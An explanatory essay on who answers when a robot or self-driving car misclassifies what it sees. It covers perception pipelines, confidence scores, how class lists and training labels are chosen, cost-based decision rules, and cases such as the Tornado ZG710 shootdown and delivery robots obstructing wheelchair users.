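# Who answers when a robot misclassifies what it sees

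## How a robot comes to apply classes that people chose

Self-driving cars, delivery robots and other robots that move among people use software to sort what their sensors detect into classes such as pedestrian, vehicle and bicycle. People choose these classes and supply or approve the examples from which the software learns to recognise them. Once the robot is at work, the software classifies each object many times a second, and the robot moves accordingly without anyone checking the result first. A misclassification can make a car brake unnecessarily or drive on towards someone. If someone is injured, that person, the manufacturer and perhaps a court need to know who should answer for the error.

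Engineers, philosophers and lawyers all work on the question of who answers when a robot misclassifies what it sees, but they use some of the same words to mean different things. "Autonomous" and "control" cause the most confusion. The different meanings are easier to sort out once the reader knows how the machinery works.

The following example and its numbers are invented. A knee-high wheeled robot carries groceries along a town's pavements at walking pace. It has cameras and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. A manufacturer builds the robot and writes its software, and a delivery company runs a fleet of them. The robot's class list has two entries, person and obstacle. The robot stops two metres short of a person and waits. It steers round an obstacle with thirty centimetres to spare, on the assumption that bollards and bins don't move.

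### From sensor to action

*To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025) describes driving software as typically a chain of four stages: sensing, perception, planning and control. Sensing collects raw measurements, and perception turns them into a list of objects in several steps. Detection finds an object and draws a box round it; classification, usually part of the same computation, gives the box a class. Tracking links the boxes from one moment to the next, so that each object has one identity and a history of positions. Path prediction uses that history to estimate where the object will go in the next few seconds. Some predictors rely on hand-written models of motion, but most current ones learn from recordings how road users tend to move.

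The next step is motion planning, which *Software tools for the cognitive development of autonomous robots* (Jiménez, 2017) describes as the geometric problem of finding a way to move from a start to a goal without hitting anything, given a description of the free space. Control then converts the planned path into commands for the motors and brakes.

Suppose a woman walks towards the delivery robot. The software detects a shape, labels it a person, links it to the shape it detected a moment earlier and predicts that she will cross the robot's path in two seconds. The planner then stops the robot. If the software had labelled her an "obstacle", it would have predicted that she would stay where she was, and the planner would have steered towards a gap that was about to close. The planner works only from the object list, so it cannot correct the mistake. Stratil and colleagues count the spread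 of detection errors through tracking into prediction among the main weaknesses of the chain. Labels can also change from moment to moment. Before the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, a test car's software classified a woman pushing a bicycle as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle.

### How software learns a class, and what its scores mean

A neural network learns to recognise people from a large set of images in which annotators have marked them, not from a written description of what a person looks like. The network consists of simple computing units joined by weighted connections. At first the weights are arbitrary, and so are the network's answers. A training procedure repeatedly compares the answers with the annotators' labels and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, until the engineers accept the performance. The robot then applies the finished weights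 to scenes that no annotator has labelled. Jiménez concludes that "the semantic content has been previously given by humans", which is right about what the classes mean but less true of how the network tells them apart.

For each object, many networks compute a raw number for every class and convert these numbers into confidence scores that add up to one. With *a* as the raw number for person and *b* as the raw number for obstacle, the usual conversion is:

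score for person = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

If *a* is 2.00 and *b* is 1.15, the scores are 0.70 for person and 0.30 for obstacle. If the robot then sees a fox, the network finds little sign of either class, and the raw numbers are −3.00 and −3.85. The score for person is still 0.70, because the formula uses only the difference between the two numbers and has no way to express "neither".

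A score of 0.70 may not mean that a model has a 70% chance of being right. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, describes a model as calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it gives a score of 80%. Lane reports that many studies have found classifiers overconfident, although some recent designs are among the best calibrated. Engineers can correct the scores after training. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), such a correction brought detectors' scores significantly closer to their real rate of success. But in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025), a correction fitted to image regions of one size lost its benefit on regions of other sizes.

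Calibration is a property of many labels, not of one. A single object either belongs to the class or does not, so one accident isn't enough to tell whether a score of 0.70 was too high. Lane also points out that a safe action may depend on the less likely classes, if a mistake about them would cause severe harm. For example, a 30% chance that the thing ahead is a person is a good reason to slow down, whatever the top label is.

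### Objects that are not on the list

Most detectors in use still work from a fixed list of classes, according to *Beyond Known Objects* (2026). *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) explains that a detector may give an object outside that list one of the listed classes, with a score high enough to count, or may ignore it, since training teaches a detector to find the listed classes and treat everything else as background. Engineers set the minimum score, usually the one that gives the best results on test images of the listed classes, and the software discards any detection below it.

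Testing can easily overlook objects that a detector fails to report. Montoya and colleagues examined a standard benchmark for unfamiliar objects and found that one detector, trained on driving images, returned no detections for 59% of the pictures in one part of it. The benchmark's usual measures did not count those pictures. In their own tests, unfamiliar objects that resembled a listed class were easier to find but more often got that class's label, while very different objects were more often missed. An empty object list also does not show that the way is clear. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* notes that standard detectors do not compute the probability that a region is empty.

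The remedy is to add a class for unknown objects. In *DriveOSS* (2026), a test set for driving software, each point in a three-dimensional scan gets one of 19 known classes or the class "outlier". The software scores how anomalous each point is and labels points above a fixed threshold as outliers. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) similarly treats low confidence as a sign that an object may be unknown. So people also chose to include the "unknown" class, and in both systems they chose how to set its threshold. A robot with such a class can label a fox as unknown if the fox's score falls on the right side of the threshold, but it can still mistake the fox for a person.

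### What people fix beforehand and what the machine works out alone

By the time the delivery robot leaves the depot, people have already settled a good deal:

| What people fix | Who fixes it | In the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Class list | Manufacturer's engineers | Person, obstacle |
| Training examples | Manufacturer and its data suppliers | Recordings of pavements, with labels |
| Labelling instructions | Manufacturer, for the annotators | "Mark anyone on foot as a person" |
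| Threshold | Manufacturer's engineers | Stop for a person at a score of 0.60 or more |
| Operating limits | Manufacturer and delivery company | Pavements of one town, in daylight, without snow |

Operating limits do not always match what the technology can do. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering association's reference document on automated driving, notes that a manufacturer may also set them for business reasons such as revenue or risk management.

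During training, the machine works out for itself which features to use to tell the classes apart, and engineers cannot simply read those features off the weights. In *Autonomy*, a handbook chapter on self-governing machines, Wheeler recounts an experiment with a network that had learned to sort pictures into cars and non-cars. When researchers altered pictures of cars by amounts too small for people to notice, the network labelled them non-cars. The experiment shows that a network can agree with people on thousands of examples and still be using different features. It does not measure how often a street scene would have the same effect, because the researchers altered the pictures on purpose.

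The other is the label for the object in front of the robot now. Suppose a man kneels on the pavement to tie his shoelace, and the software scores him 0.55 as a person and 0.45 as an obstacle. Person is the likelier class, but its score is below the threshold, so the robot treats him as an obstacle and steers past at thirty centimetres. The engineers had decided how the robot would treat any object with that score, but nobody had decided that this man would get it.

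Newer "end-to-end" models run from raw sensor data to a planned path, or directly to steering and acceleration. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) gives the example of Tesla, which replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules in its driving software with a single network in 2024. Such a model may never produce a label that an investigator could call wrong. The term is loose, however. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) stresses that these systems keep internal structure, and according to *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026), some of them learn to detect objects as a side task. People still shape how the model drives, but they do it by choosing which human driving it should imitate and which results earn a reward in later training. Other detectors accept their classes as typed words, so the delivery company could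 add "fox" without any new labelling. What the detector identified as a fox would still depend on the captioned pictures in its training data.

### What "autonomous" does and does not mean

An engineer would call the delivery robot autonomous because it passes the kneeling man without consulting anyone. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), the international standards body's glossary, defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), a draft revision, keeps this definition and allows for degrees of autonomy. Even a robot vacuum cleaner has some. "Intended" refers to the intentions of the people who built or deployed the robot.

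For moral philosophers in the tradition that goes back to Kant, by contrast, autonomous beings govern themselves by principles they can recognise as their own, which is part of why it makes sense to blame them. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2020), in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, warn that using the same word in both senses encourages people to go from describing what a machine does to making claims about its moral standing. SAE International avoids the word, partly because even the most advanced driving systems run on algorithms and obey their users' commands, and so are not "self-governing".

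Wheeler keeps the word "autonomy" but treats it as a matter of degree. He starts from three measures proposed by the philosopher Margaret Boden: how far a system's own history has shaped its behaviour, how far its behaviour arises from within it rather than from an outside design, and how far it can reflect on its own workings and change them. He adds that full autonomy would require the capacity to form a plan for one's own life and revise it in the light of experience. The delivery robot has some autonomy on the first measure, because training shaped its weights, and none on the third. Wheeler considers self-driving cars autonomous only in the milder sense that people have ceded some control to them, and he concludes that a car is not the kind of thing one can blame. Better perception would not change that conclusion, because it does not depend on how well the car drives.

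Jiménez goes further, holding that the morality of a robot's actions is the morality of its designers, programmers or users. This claim needs a separate argument, because even if a robot can't properly be blamed, there may be no person who can be. Philosophers call such a case a responsibility gap.

### Five ways to be connected to an accident

Suppose the robot clips the kneeling man and breaks his wrist. Several people are connected to the injury, each in a different way.

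The customer who ordered the groceries is part of the cause, since the robot would have been elsewhere without her order, but nobody would hold her responsible for what happened.

Control is the power to determine or change what the robot does, and it takes more than one form. A member of the delivery company's staff could have halted the robot with a remote stop button. The engineer who set the threshold at 0.60 had determined months earlier how the robot would respond to a score of 0.55, but could not intervene on the day. For this reason, SAE International discourages using the word "control" without qualification. It advises anyone who uses the word to specify which goals, inputs, processes and outputs a human designer determined, and what authority people or computers have over the rest.

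Accountability means having to explain a decision and face the consequences. The manufacturer's head of safety must answer to the town council for the threshold, even if her predecessor approved it before she took the job. Moral responsibility is about who deserves the blame. If an engineer read test results in which the robot kept missing kneeling people, and released the software without telling anyone, he would deserve blame even if the council never learned his name.

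Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to undergo punishment. Where the law makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products regardless of fault, the manufacturer may owe the man damages for his wrist even though all its engineers took reasonable care.

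## Choosing the classes

The delivery robot's manufacturer told its annotators to mark anyone on foot as a person. A woman in a wheelchair is not on foot, so the annotators either left her unmarked or labelled her as a bollard. This could have happened without anyone at the company intending it. It followed from decisions about which things get a class, what each class covers, what happens to things that fit no class, and how the robot behaves towards each. These decisions produce a short written list, and after an accident an investigator can ask who approved it and why.

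### Lists that come with the data

The list of classes may have come with a dataset. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) looks back on one of the most widely used datasets, a collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore that the self-driving company nuTonomy released in full in 2019. Its annotators sorted objects into 23 classes, but the detection benchmark, which researchers use to compare their software, has only ten.

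According to the supplement to *nuScenes* (2020), the team reduced 23 classes to ten by merging similar classes and removing those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. Adults, children, construction workers and police officers all became "pedestrian". Wheelchairs, strollers, animals, debris, ambulances and police cars became "void", so the benchmark gives no credit for finding them.

Such a cut-off makes sense for a competition, because a handful of examples is too few to rank detectors. But how often wheelchairs appear in two cities' traffic has little to do with how important it is not to hit one. The benchmark can even discourage researchers from looking for the missing classes. Deniz and Koçyiğit (2026), in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, point out that a system loses points for drawing a correct box around a police car.

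The nuScenes team worried about rare classes. Most researchers using KITTI, an older benchmark, had reported results for cars alone, so the team made its main score an average over all classes. That average includes bicycles and construction vehicles, but not wheelchairs, which the team had cut from the list. Other datasets have even shorter lists, such as the Waymo Open Dataset, which has annotations for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. *PMMA* (2026), which introduces a dataset of people with mobility aids, notes that the common driving datasets do not separate pedestrians who use such aids from those who don't.

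A manufacturer can write a longer list of classes for its own vehicles. If it adopts a benchmark's list instead, it also adopts a decision about which people to include, made by the organisers of a research competition.

### Deriving classes from duties

In *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, Mori, Brown and Peters (2023) start from what the car has to do. They give two things separate classes only if there is a reason to treat them differently or to recognise them separately. Their method has three steps, and most of the work is in the first.

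They chose the German road traffic regulations as an example and read them from the position of an ordinary car without special rights. They extracted every duty of the car and the conditions under which it applies. For instance, one rule requires vehicles to let pedestrians cross at a pedestrian crossing. This rule involves three kinds of object, because the car must let the pedestrian cross but only has to perceive the crossing and the carriageway. Some duties are implicit, such as not colliding with things that could do harm.

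This gives a list of objects, each with a set of duties. Some of the objects overlap, since a bus is also a vehicle, so Mori and colleagues used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to pass the duties of the general term down to the specific one. They then merged objects whose duties coincided. If D(*x*) is the set of duties towards *x*, two objects belong in the same legal category exactly when

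D(*x*) = D(*y*)

The 39 legal categories form a tree with seven levels. The root covers things towards which the car has no duties, and each further category includes the duties of the one above it and adds to them. Where a category could go in several places, the penalties in Germany's catalogue of traffic fines determined its position. About half of the categories are places and other things that a car cannot collide with.

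The second step considers safety. Traffic law forbids harming anyone but doesn't rank collisions, so Mori and colleagues used size and rigidity to separate obstacles that would probably injure someone from those that would not. They also set apart vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, and anyone or anything that may move erratically, such as children and animals. These distinctions added only six categories, because the legal duties already captured most of the differences.

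The third step sorts objects by appearance, because annotators and networks both need classes they can recognise. A tree and a wall can involve the same duties but look nothing alike. Mori and colleagues therefore added 55 kinds of object named in the legal text and 25 from existing datasets. They report a final total of 49 legal and safety categories and 100 perceptual ones, somewhat more than the separate steps' counts combined. By either count, the list is much longer than the 23 detection classes of nuScenes, the most in any driving dataset they examined. They found only limited agreement between their categories and those of the datasets.

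The main benefit for someone who has to defend a class list is that each class comes with a reason. An engineer who wants to drop a class can look up which duties the car could no longer fulfil. Someone who objects to the list can point to the rule it fails to cover.

Mori and colleagues state most of the method's limits themselves. They used one country's law, and nobody knows how similar a tree based on another country's law would be. They left out anything that changes over time, including whether a traffic light is red. Sorting objects by safety took expert judgement, and nobody has tested whether a car using these classes drives better. The method also has the same gaps as the law. Traffic regulations address human drivers, so they don't spell out what drivers already know, such as that a person carrying a wardrobe is still a person.

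A more recent method uses a language model to read the law. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026), each legal provision has tags for the circumstances in which it applies. The software retrieves a provision when the current scene has all of its tags, and the language model then sorts the text into what the car must do and what it must not do. The model works out the duties for each scene instead of once for each class, but people still chose the tags. If the scene description has no tag for a wheelchair user, the software will never retrieve a provision that requires that tag.

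### Why the direction of a mistake matters

Some confusions are harmless. Mori and colleagues give the example of a car that mistakes a tree for a pole, since it avoids both. Mistaking a person for a pole can cause harm. The harm also often depends on which class is mistaken for which. A car that takes a dog for a child brakes harder than it needs to, which loses time and may startle the driver behind, but a car that takes a child for a dog may fail to give way to the child. Several earlier proposals measured how serious a confusion is by how far apart the two classes lie in the tree of classes. That distance is the same in both directions, so it misses this difference.

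Engineers can write such differences into the software. Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022), in *What Should AI See?*, describe a rule that picks the label with the lowest expected cost. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the object really belongs to class *y*, and *c*(*k*, *y*) the cost of labelling it *k* when it is *y*. Then

expected cost of label *k* = sum over all classes *y* of *c*(*k*, *y*) × *p*(*y*)

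In one example, the software gives a patch of the picture a 60% probability of being street and a 40% probability of being a dog. The engineers have decided that overlooking a dog is twice as bad as seeing one that isn't there. The label "street" then has an expected loss of 2 × 0.40 = 0.80, and "dog" has 1 × 0.60 = 0.60. The software uses the label with the lower expected loss, "dog", although street is more likely.

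Most software picks the most probable class. Mathematically, this is the same as minimizing expected loss with every error weighted equally, so overlooking a pedestrian counts as much as mistaking a building for a tree. A team that uses this rule has made an ethical choice, and a strange one, even if it never discussed how serious each error is.

How much the table matters is clear from an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers. Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, took a trained network and a standard set of street pictures, and changed nothing but the costs. One table put the public first and another the passengers of the car; the third was the usual one with equal costs. For people in the street area of the picture, the results were:

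| Cost table | Share of people's image area found | Share of "person" labels that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Public first | 99.8% | 41.1% |
| All errors equal | 95.0% | 89.9% |
| Passengers first | 70.1% | 93.9% |

On the pavement, the network found only 54.8% with the passengers-first table. The researchers made up the two extreme tables, and a real car has other sensors, so these figures don't describe any vehicle on the road. They do show that the same network, given the same picture, can find nearly everyone or miss a large share of people, depending on numbers that someone entered. The public-first table has a drawback too, since a car that often sees people who aren't there will keep braking unnecessarily.

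It is less clear who should choose the numbers. The 2022 study lists engineers, companies, philosophers, standards bodies, politicians, judges and the public as candidates. The researchers surveyed the public online and collected 5,045 proposals for how serious particular confusions are. People asked to judge as a passenger gave significantly different answers from people asked to judge as someone outside the car, and the differences were large enough to affect which pedestrians the software detected at a critical distance. So asking the public doesn't settle the question unless someone first decides which perspective the public should take. The researchers neither recommend the resulting tables nor advise against them.

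Developers sometimes fill in the table themselves. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) assigns a severity to every possible mix-up between two traffic signs, depending on both the true sign and the wrong one, and estimates from test results how often each mix-up happens. Another approach needs no table. Since 2020 the nuScenes benchmark has also measured how much a planner's intended path changes when it receives a detector's object list instead of the human labels, so a confusion that doesn't change the path isn't penalized. However, this measure depends on the quality of the planner. If the planner treats children and dogs alike, confusing them will look harmless.

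### A class that was too wide: Tornado ZG710

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second, ZG710, had just begun its descent and was at almost 18,000 feet when a missile from a US Army Patriot battery destroyed it, killing the pilot and navigator. The Patriot, a ground-based air defence system, had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters.

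According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The track met all the criteria for the anti-radiation missile class. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

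Patriot's missile class came from criteria that people had programmed into the computer, not from a neural network. The criteria included a flight profile and the lack of an IFF reply, and were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board of inquiry called them "very broad", and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

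A broad class can protect a battery's crew from a missile that intelligence did not know the enemy had. It also lets the army use one set of criteria in every theatre of war, without revising the software before each deployment. But the harm from a false alarm depends on what the class triggers. If the symbol had only prompted a call to headquarters, broad criteria would have wasted some of the crew's time. Here they could lead to a launch within a minute, in airspace full of friendly aircraft. The information needed for a narrower class was also available, since the board spoke of a *known* threat.

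The board did not blame the criteria alone. It found these other contributory factors:

| Factor | What the board found |
|---|---|
| Rules of engagement | Not robust enough to prevent the crew from firing at a friendly aircraft classified as a missile |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system; they practised on generic threats, not on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms |
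| Operation without a direct link to headquarters | Communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace |
| Patriot's IFF procedures | The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used |
| The Tornado's IFF | A fault, most likely in the power supply, of which the aircrew had no warning |
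| Aircraft routing and airspace control | The return procedures did not take account of where the batteries stood and where their missiles could reach |
| Orders and instructions | The guidance for aircrew on flying without IFF was misleading |

The summary describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning cut off from its headquarters, which is not how engineers or philosophers use the word. The board also concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Under the doctrine, the crew were supposed to act during the short time that the label was wrong.

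US Central Command instead attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found no negligence by the Patriot crew and reported that nobody had faced charges or discipline. The American and British accounts are compatible. A working transponder would have saved the aircraft, and a tighter class might have saved it even with the transponder broken. But only the British board treated the width of the class as a fault in itself. Neither published account names the people who set or approved the criteria, so clearing the crew left nobody to answer for them. The British could do little about this because the system was American, but they published a recommendation that their liaison officers follow up on what the US did next.

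### Redrawing the delivery robot's list

The manufacturer of the delivery robot can apply the same test as Mori and colleagues, which is whether the robot has to do anything for this thing that it doesn't have to do for the others. The first case is a man carrying a large box that hides his head and chest. The robot has to do the same for him as for any other pedestrian, so he needs no class of his own. But the definition of "person" needs to be better. The old instruction, "anyone on foot", covers him, but an annotator who sees a box with legs might mark only the legs or only the box. A better version would be "every human being, whatever their posture and whatever they are carrying, with the load inside the outline".

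Someone on foot can step round a stopped robot, but someone in a wheelchair may have no room to pass, and a robot waiting on a dropped kerb can leave them stuck in the road. One reason to give wheelchair users a separate class is that the robot should leave them a clear path as well as stopping for them.

Even when a robot labels someone correctly, the label is of little use to them if the behaviour attached to it suits only people who can step aside. This may have been the problem in a collision in West Hollywood in September 2025. According to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), a Serve Robotics robot repeatedly swerved into the path of Mark Chaney, who was riding a mobility scooter, and then braked. Chaney, who was accelerating to get past, ran into it. The company said that a system meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and give way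 to them had instead put the robot in his way, and that the robot then came to a full stop, its "fail-safe state", because it sensed a pedestrian close by. The company also said it designs and tests its robots to get safely around wheelchairs and similar devices. Nothing in this account shows that the robot misclassified Chaney. It may have correctly identified him as a person and then done what its designers had thought safe for a person.

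The new class can be divided more or less finely. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes an indoor dataset with five classes: pedestrians, people in wheelchairs, people pushing someone in a wheelchair, people with crutches, and people with walking frames. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, separate manual from powered chairs, which matters for a vehicle that has to take one on board. The delivery robot can treat both kinds as one class because it should move out of the way of either. That class still needs examples of many kinds of chair, because wheelchairs differ widely in frame, propulsion and appearance, and the occupant or accessories may hide the parts that identify them (Ahmed et al., 2026).

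A simpler solution for children and dogs is to put them in one class. Mistaking a child for a dog is the dangerous error, but only if the robot takes less care around dogs. On a pavement, at walking pace, the manufacturer can have the robot give both the same wide berth, so confusing them no longer has any consequences. A car on a fast road could not do this as easily, because braking hard for every animal creates dangers of its own.

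The revised list might look like this:

| Class | What it includes | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Adults in any posture, with anything they carry | Stops two metres short and waits |
| Person using a mobility aid | Wheelchairs, scooters, walking frames, crutches, and anyone pushing a chair | Moves to the edge early and keeps a clear path; never stops on a dropped kerb |
| Child or animal | Anything alive that may change direction suddenly | Stops three metres short and waits |
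| Fixed obstacle | Bollards, bins, bus shelters | Steers round with thirty centimetres to spare |
| Unknown | Anything detected that fits none of the above | Slows down and passes with at least a metre to spare; if there is no room, pulls over to the edge and calls the delivery company |

The last row is the hardest to defend. Treating unknown things as obstacles is convenient but sometimes disastrous. The software in Uber's test car in Tempe treated objects it classed as "other" as stationary, and it did not allow for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Treating unknown things as people would make the robot stop for every plastic bag, often in somebody's way. There is usually no broader class to fall back on either. Mori and colleagues looked for categories in their tree that could serve as a cautious guess for others, and found only two, because most confusions between legal categories lead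 the car to break some rule. The manufacturer therefore has to choose a behaviour that is tolerable in the worst likely case, which on a pavement is that the unknown object is a person.

Even a good list of classes does not prevent every failure. The OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026) records robots in Chicago and Valence that ran into shelters and shattered the glass. Shelters plainly belong on the list of obstacles, but listing them does not help a robot that never detects the glass.

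The manufacturer also can't foresee every situation from its office. *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* reports that Chicago, where about 100 such robots operate in a pilot programme, has added a category for them to its 311 complaint service. The designers may not have expected a robot to block a wheelchair user's way, but after repeated complaints they can't claim they didn't know it could happen.

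### When the list becomes a prompt

Adding a class traditionally means labelling new examples and retraining the software. Open-vocabulary detectors, which accept typed words, need neither, but someone still has to choose the words.

Deniz and Koçyiğit built such a system from SAM 3, a model that outlines every instance of a named thing in a picture, and used lidar to turn the outlines into positions. Their class list was thirteen typed prompts. The first version included "person", which also picked out people on advertising billboards. Changing it to "pedestrian" solved the problem. But the engineers can't define the word themselves. Whether "pedestrian" includes someone in a wheelchair, or a man kneeling to tie his shoelace, now depends on how the word was used in SAM 3's training data. Their benchmark, again nuScenes, doesn't score wheelchairs, so it can't answer the question for them.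 Deniz and Koçyiğit list children, strollers and road debris among the prompts that still need a benchmark.

Their results also distinguish finding an object from naming it. The system outlined and correctly named 84% of the objects within range, and outlined but misnamed another 3%. It misnamed 19% of the construction vehicles, usually as "truck", and 14% of the traffic cones, usually as "barrier". Adding prompts such as "excavator" and "bulldozer" helped with the construction vehicles. So the designers were still deciding how wide a class should be, now by trying different words.

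Waymo, which operates robotaxis, has published a detector that separates finding objects from labelling them. The detector, described in *3D Open-Vocabulary Detection via Visual Alignment and Generative Captions* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), first draws boxes round objects without regard to class. For each box it also computes a string of numbers that represents what the object looks like, and compares this with the numbers for each text description that a user supplies. The closest description becomes the label. The paper measures performance by average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards both finding objects and not reporting false ones. On the Waymo Open Dataset, the detector scored 42.3 for cyclists, compared with 7.5 for the best earlier method of the same kind, but it scored slightly lower than that method for pedestrians and vehicles.

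The detector learned what objects look like without human class labels, but it still depended on many human choices. Waymo's researchers chose a clustering method that determines what counts as one object, and told Google's Gemini model to write captions describing each object's type, appearance, surroundings and action. Gemini's vocabulary thus partly replaced the class list. The detector assigns whichever description fits best, so if the list of descriptions lacks "wheelchair user", it will still put a wheelchair user in some other class. *Identifying the Unknown* (2026) notes that prompted detectors still need a vocabulary from the user, and that their performance depends heavily on the scope of their training data. It also describes one prompt-free mode that matches objects against a fixed built-in vocabulary, and a model called NOVIC that needs no prompts and instead draws on what an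 earlier model, CLIP, learned from captioned pictures.

Typed prompts also change who is responsible for the list of classes. If the delivery company can type in a new class, it becomes one of the designers, perhaps without realizing it. Changing a prompt takes seconds and need not leave a record, whereas retraining a detector involves many people and a lot of paperwork. A manufacturer that lets its customers edit the prompts should at least record who changed which word and when, and say which prompts it has tested.

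Other researchers try to do without classes for the most basic task, avoiding collisions. *Beyond Known Objects* adds a test that separates objects of any kind, known or unknown, from the background, so that a car can react to fallen cargo that no annotator labelled. This improves the robot's "unknown" row but doesn't replace the other rows, because a robot that detects an object without classifying it can't determine whether to expect it to move or whether to make way for it. People also had to decide what counts as an object. To test the method, the researchers more than quadrupled the number of annotations of unknown objects in an existing dataset, and each annotation reflects somebody's judgement that a thing is worth noticing.

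Some end-to-end models have no class list at all. If the human drivers whom such a model learns to imitate tended to pass wheelchair users too closely, the model may learn to do the same, and no entry on any list would reveal it. Finding out requires collecting test scenes with wheelchair users and comparing how the car behaves around them with how it behaves around other people. Someone therefore still has to write a class list to define which groups of road users to compare.

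## Supplying and checking the training examples

Adding "person using a mobility aid" to the delivery robot's class list has no effect until the software has examples to learn from. Someone has to record streets, choose which recordings to label, write the labeling instructions, draw boxes around objects and check them. Different people usually do these jobs, often at different companies, and the people who look at the pictures rarely have any say in what counts as a person.

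### Gathering and selecting recordings

Whoever plans the recording trips decides which people can appear in the data. For nuScenes, two small electric cars recorded traffic, and the team picked scenes from the recordings. According to *data card nuScenes*, a summary sheet for the dataset, 97,959 boxes are labelled as traffic cones and 503 as wheelchairs, with wheelchairs making up 0.04% of all boxes. The number of actual wheelchairs is lower, because the same object gets a new box for every half second of recording. This imbalance can arise without anyone deciding that wheelchairs are unimportant, because ordinary traffic has many cones and few wheelchairs, and a driver who follows the planned route will record them in roughly those proportions.

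Engineers can compensate when they select images for labelling. Fong and colleagues describe how the nuScenes team chose 93,000 images for a companion dataset, nuImages. About three quarters were images that an existing detector found difficult, favouring rare classes such as bicycles and scenes with rain, snow or darkness. The team sampled the rest uniformly to keep the dataset representative. Selecting images by a detector's uncertainty works well for things the detector half recognises, but badly for things it confidently takes for background. An image of a wheelchair user whom the old detector missed completely may therefore never reach the new dataset's annotators.

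A manufacturer can also obtain pictures of rare classes from specialised datasets. *PMMA* offers more than 28,000 annotated images covering nine categories of pedestrians with mobility aids. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* describes an older indoor collection of over 17,000, taken in places such as hospitals, where there are no kerbs or rain. An engineer who buys hospital pictures for a pavement robot is therefore deciding where the robot will recognise wheelchairs, even if nobody discusses the purchase that way. Picture quality also affects recognition. Ahmed and colleagues trained several networks on one set of wheelchair pictures and tested them on 467 others. The convolutional networks, a standard design for images, did well on clean pictures and worse under strong blur.

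### Instructions and hard cases

Annotators work from a guide that someone else wrote. In the annotation company Kognic's software, project managers, developers and administrators can create and manage the guide, according to Kognic's *Annotation Instructions*. The guide lists the classes and gives rules for drawing, such as leaving the side mirrors out of the box around a car.

Even a careful guide has gaps. *Mixed Signals* (2025), a driving dataset with published definitions, puts "motorized bikes" under motorcycle and "motorized bicycles or electric bikes" under bicycle, so an annotator who sees a bicycle with a motor can follow the guide and choose either. It defines a pedestrian as someone travelling on foot, which covers a woman pushing a bicycle but does not settle whether the bicycle belongs inside her bounding box. In Tempe, the software switched between classes for a woman pushing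 a bicycle.

One way to handle hard cases is to ask several people a simpler question. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, rechecked the pedestrian labels in KITTI, the older driving dataset. Instead of relying on the question "Is this a pedestrian?", they asked eleven annotators whether the object was a real human and eleven what the human was doing. They then multiplied the shares of answers:

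score for pedestrian = share answering "real human" × share answering "walking, running or standing"

Some invented votes show how this works. For the woman with the bicycle, all eleven say she is human, nine say she is walking and two choose "other activity", which gives 1 × 9/11 = 0.82. Three of eleven take a reflection in a shop window for a real human, and everyone says it is walking, which gives 0.27. For a child half hidden by a parked van, ten say human and eight say walking, which gives 10/11 × 8/11 = 0.66. Penquitt and colleagues report results for two cut-offs, 0.5 and 0.8. The child counts as a pedestrian at 0.5 but is left out at 0.8, so whoever picks the cut-off decides whether the child is in the data.

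Now suppose the picture shows a woman in a wheelchair. All eleven annotators say she is human and sitting, so her score is 1 × 0 = 0. This may be correct for KITTI, which has a separate class for seated people. But if a manufacturer used the same two questions to identify everyone its robot must stop for, it would miss every wheelchair user and probably the man kneeling to tie his shoelace. Agreement among annotators is evidence that they understood a question in the same way, but they can agree even when the engineers have asked the wrong question.

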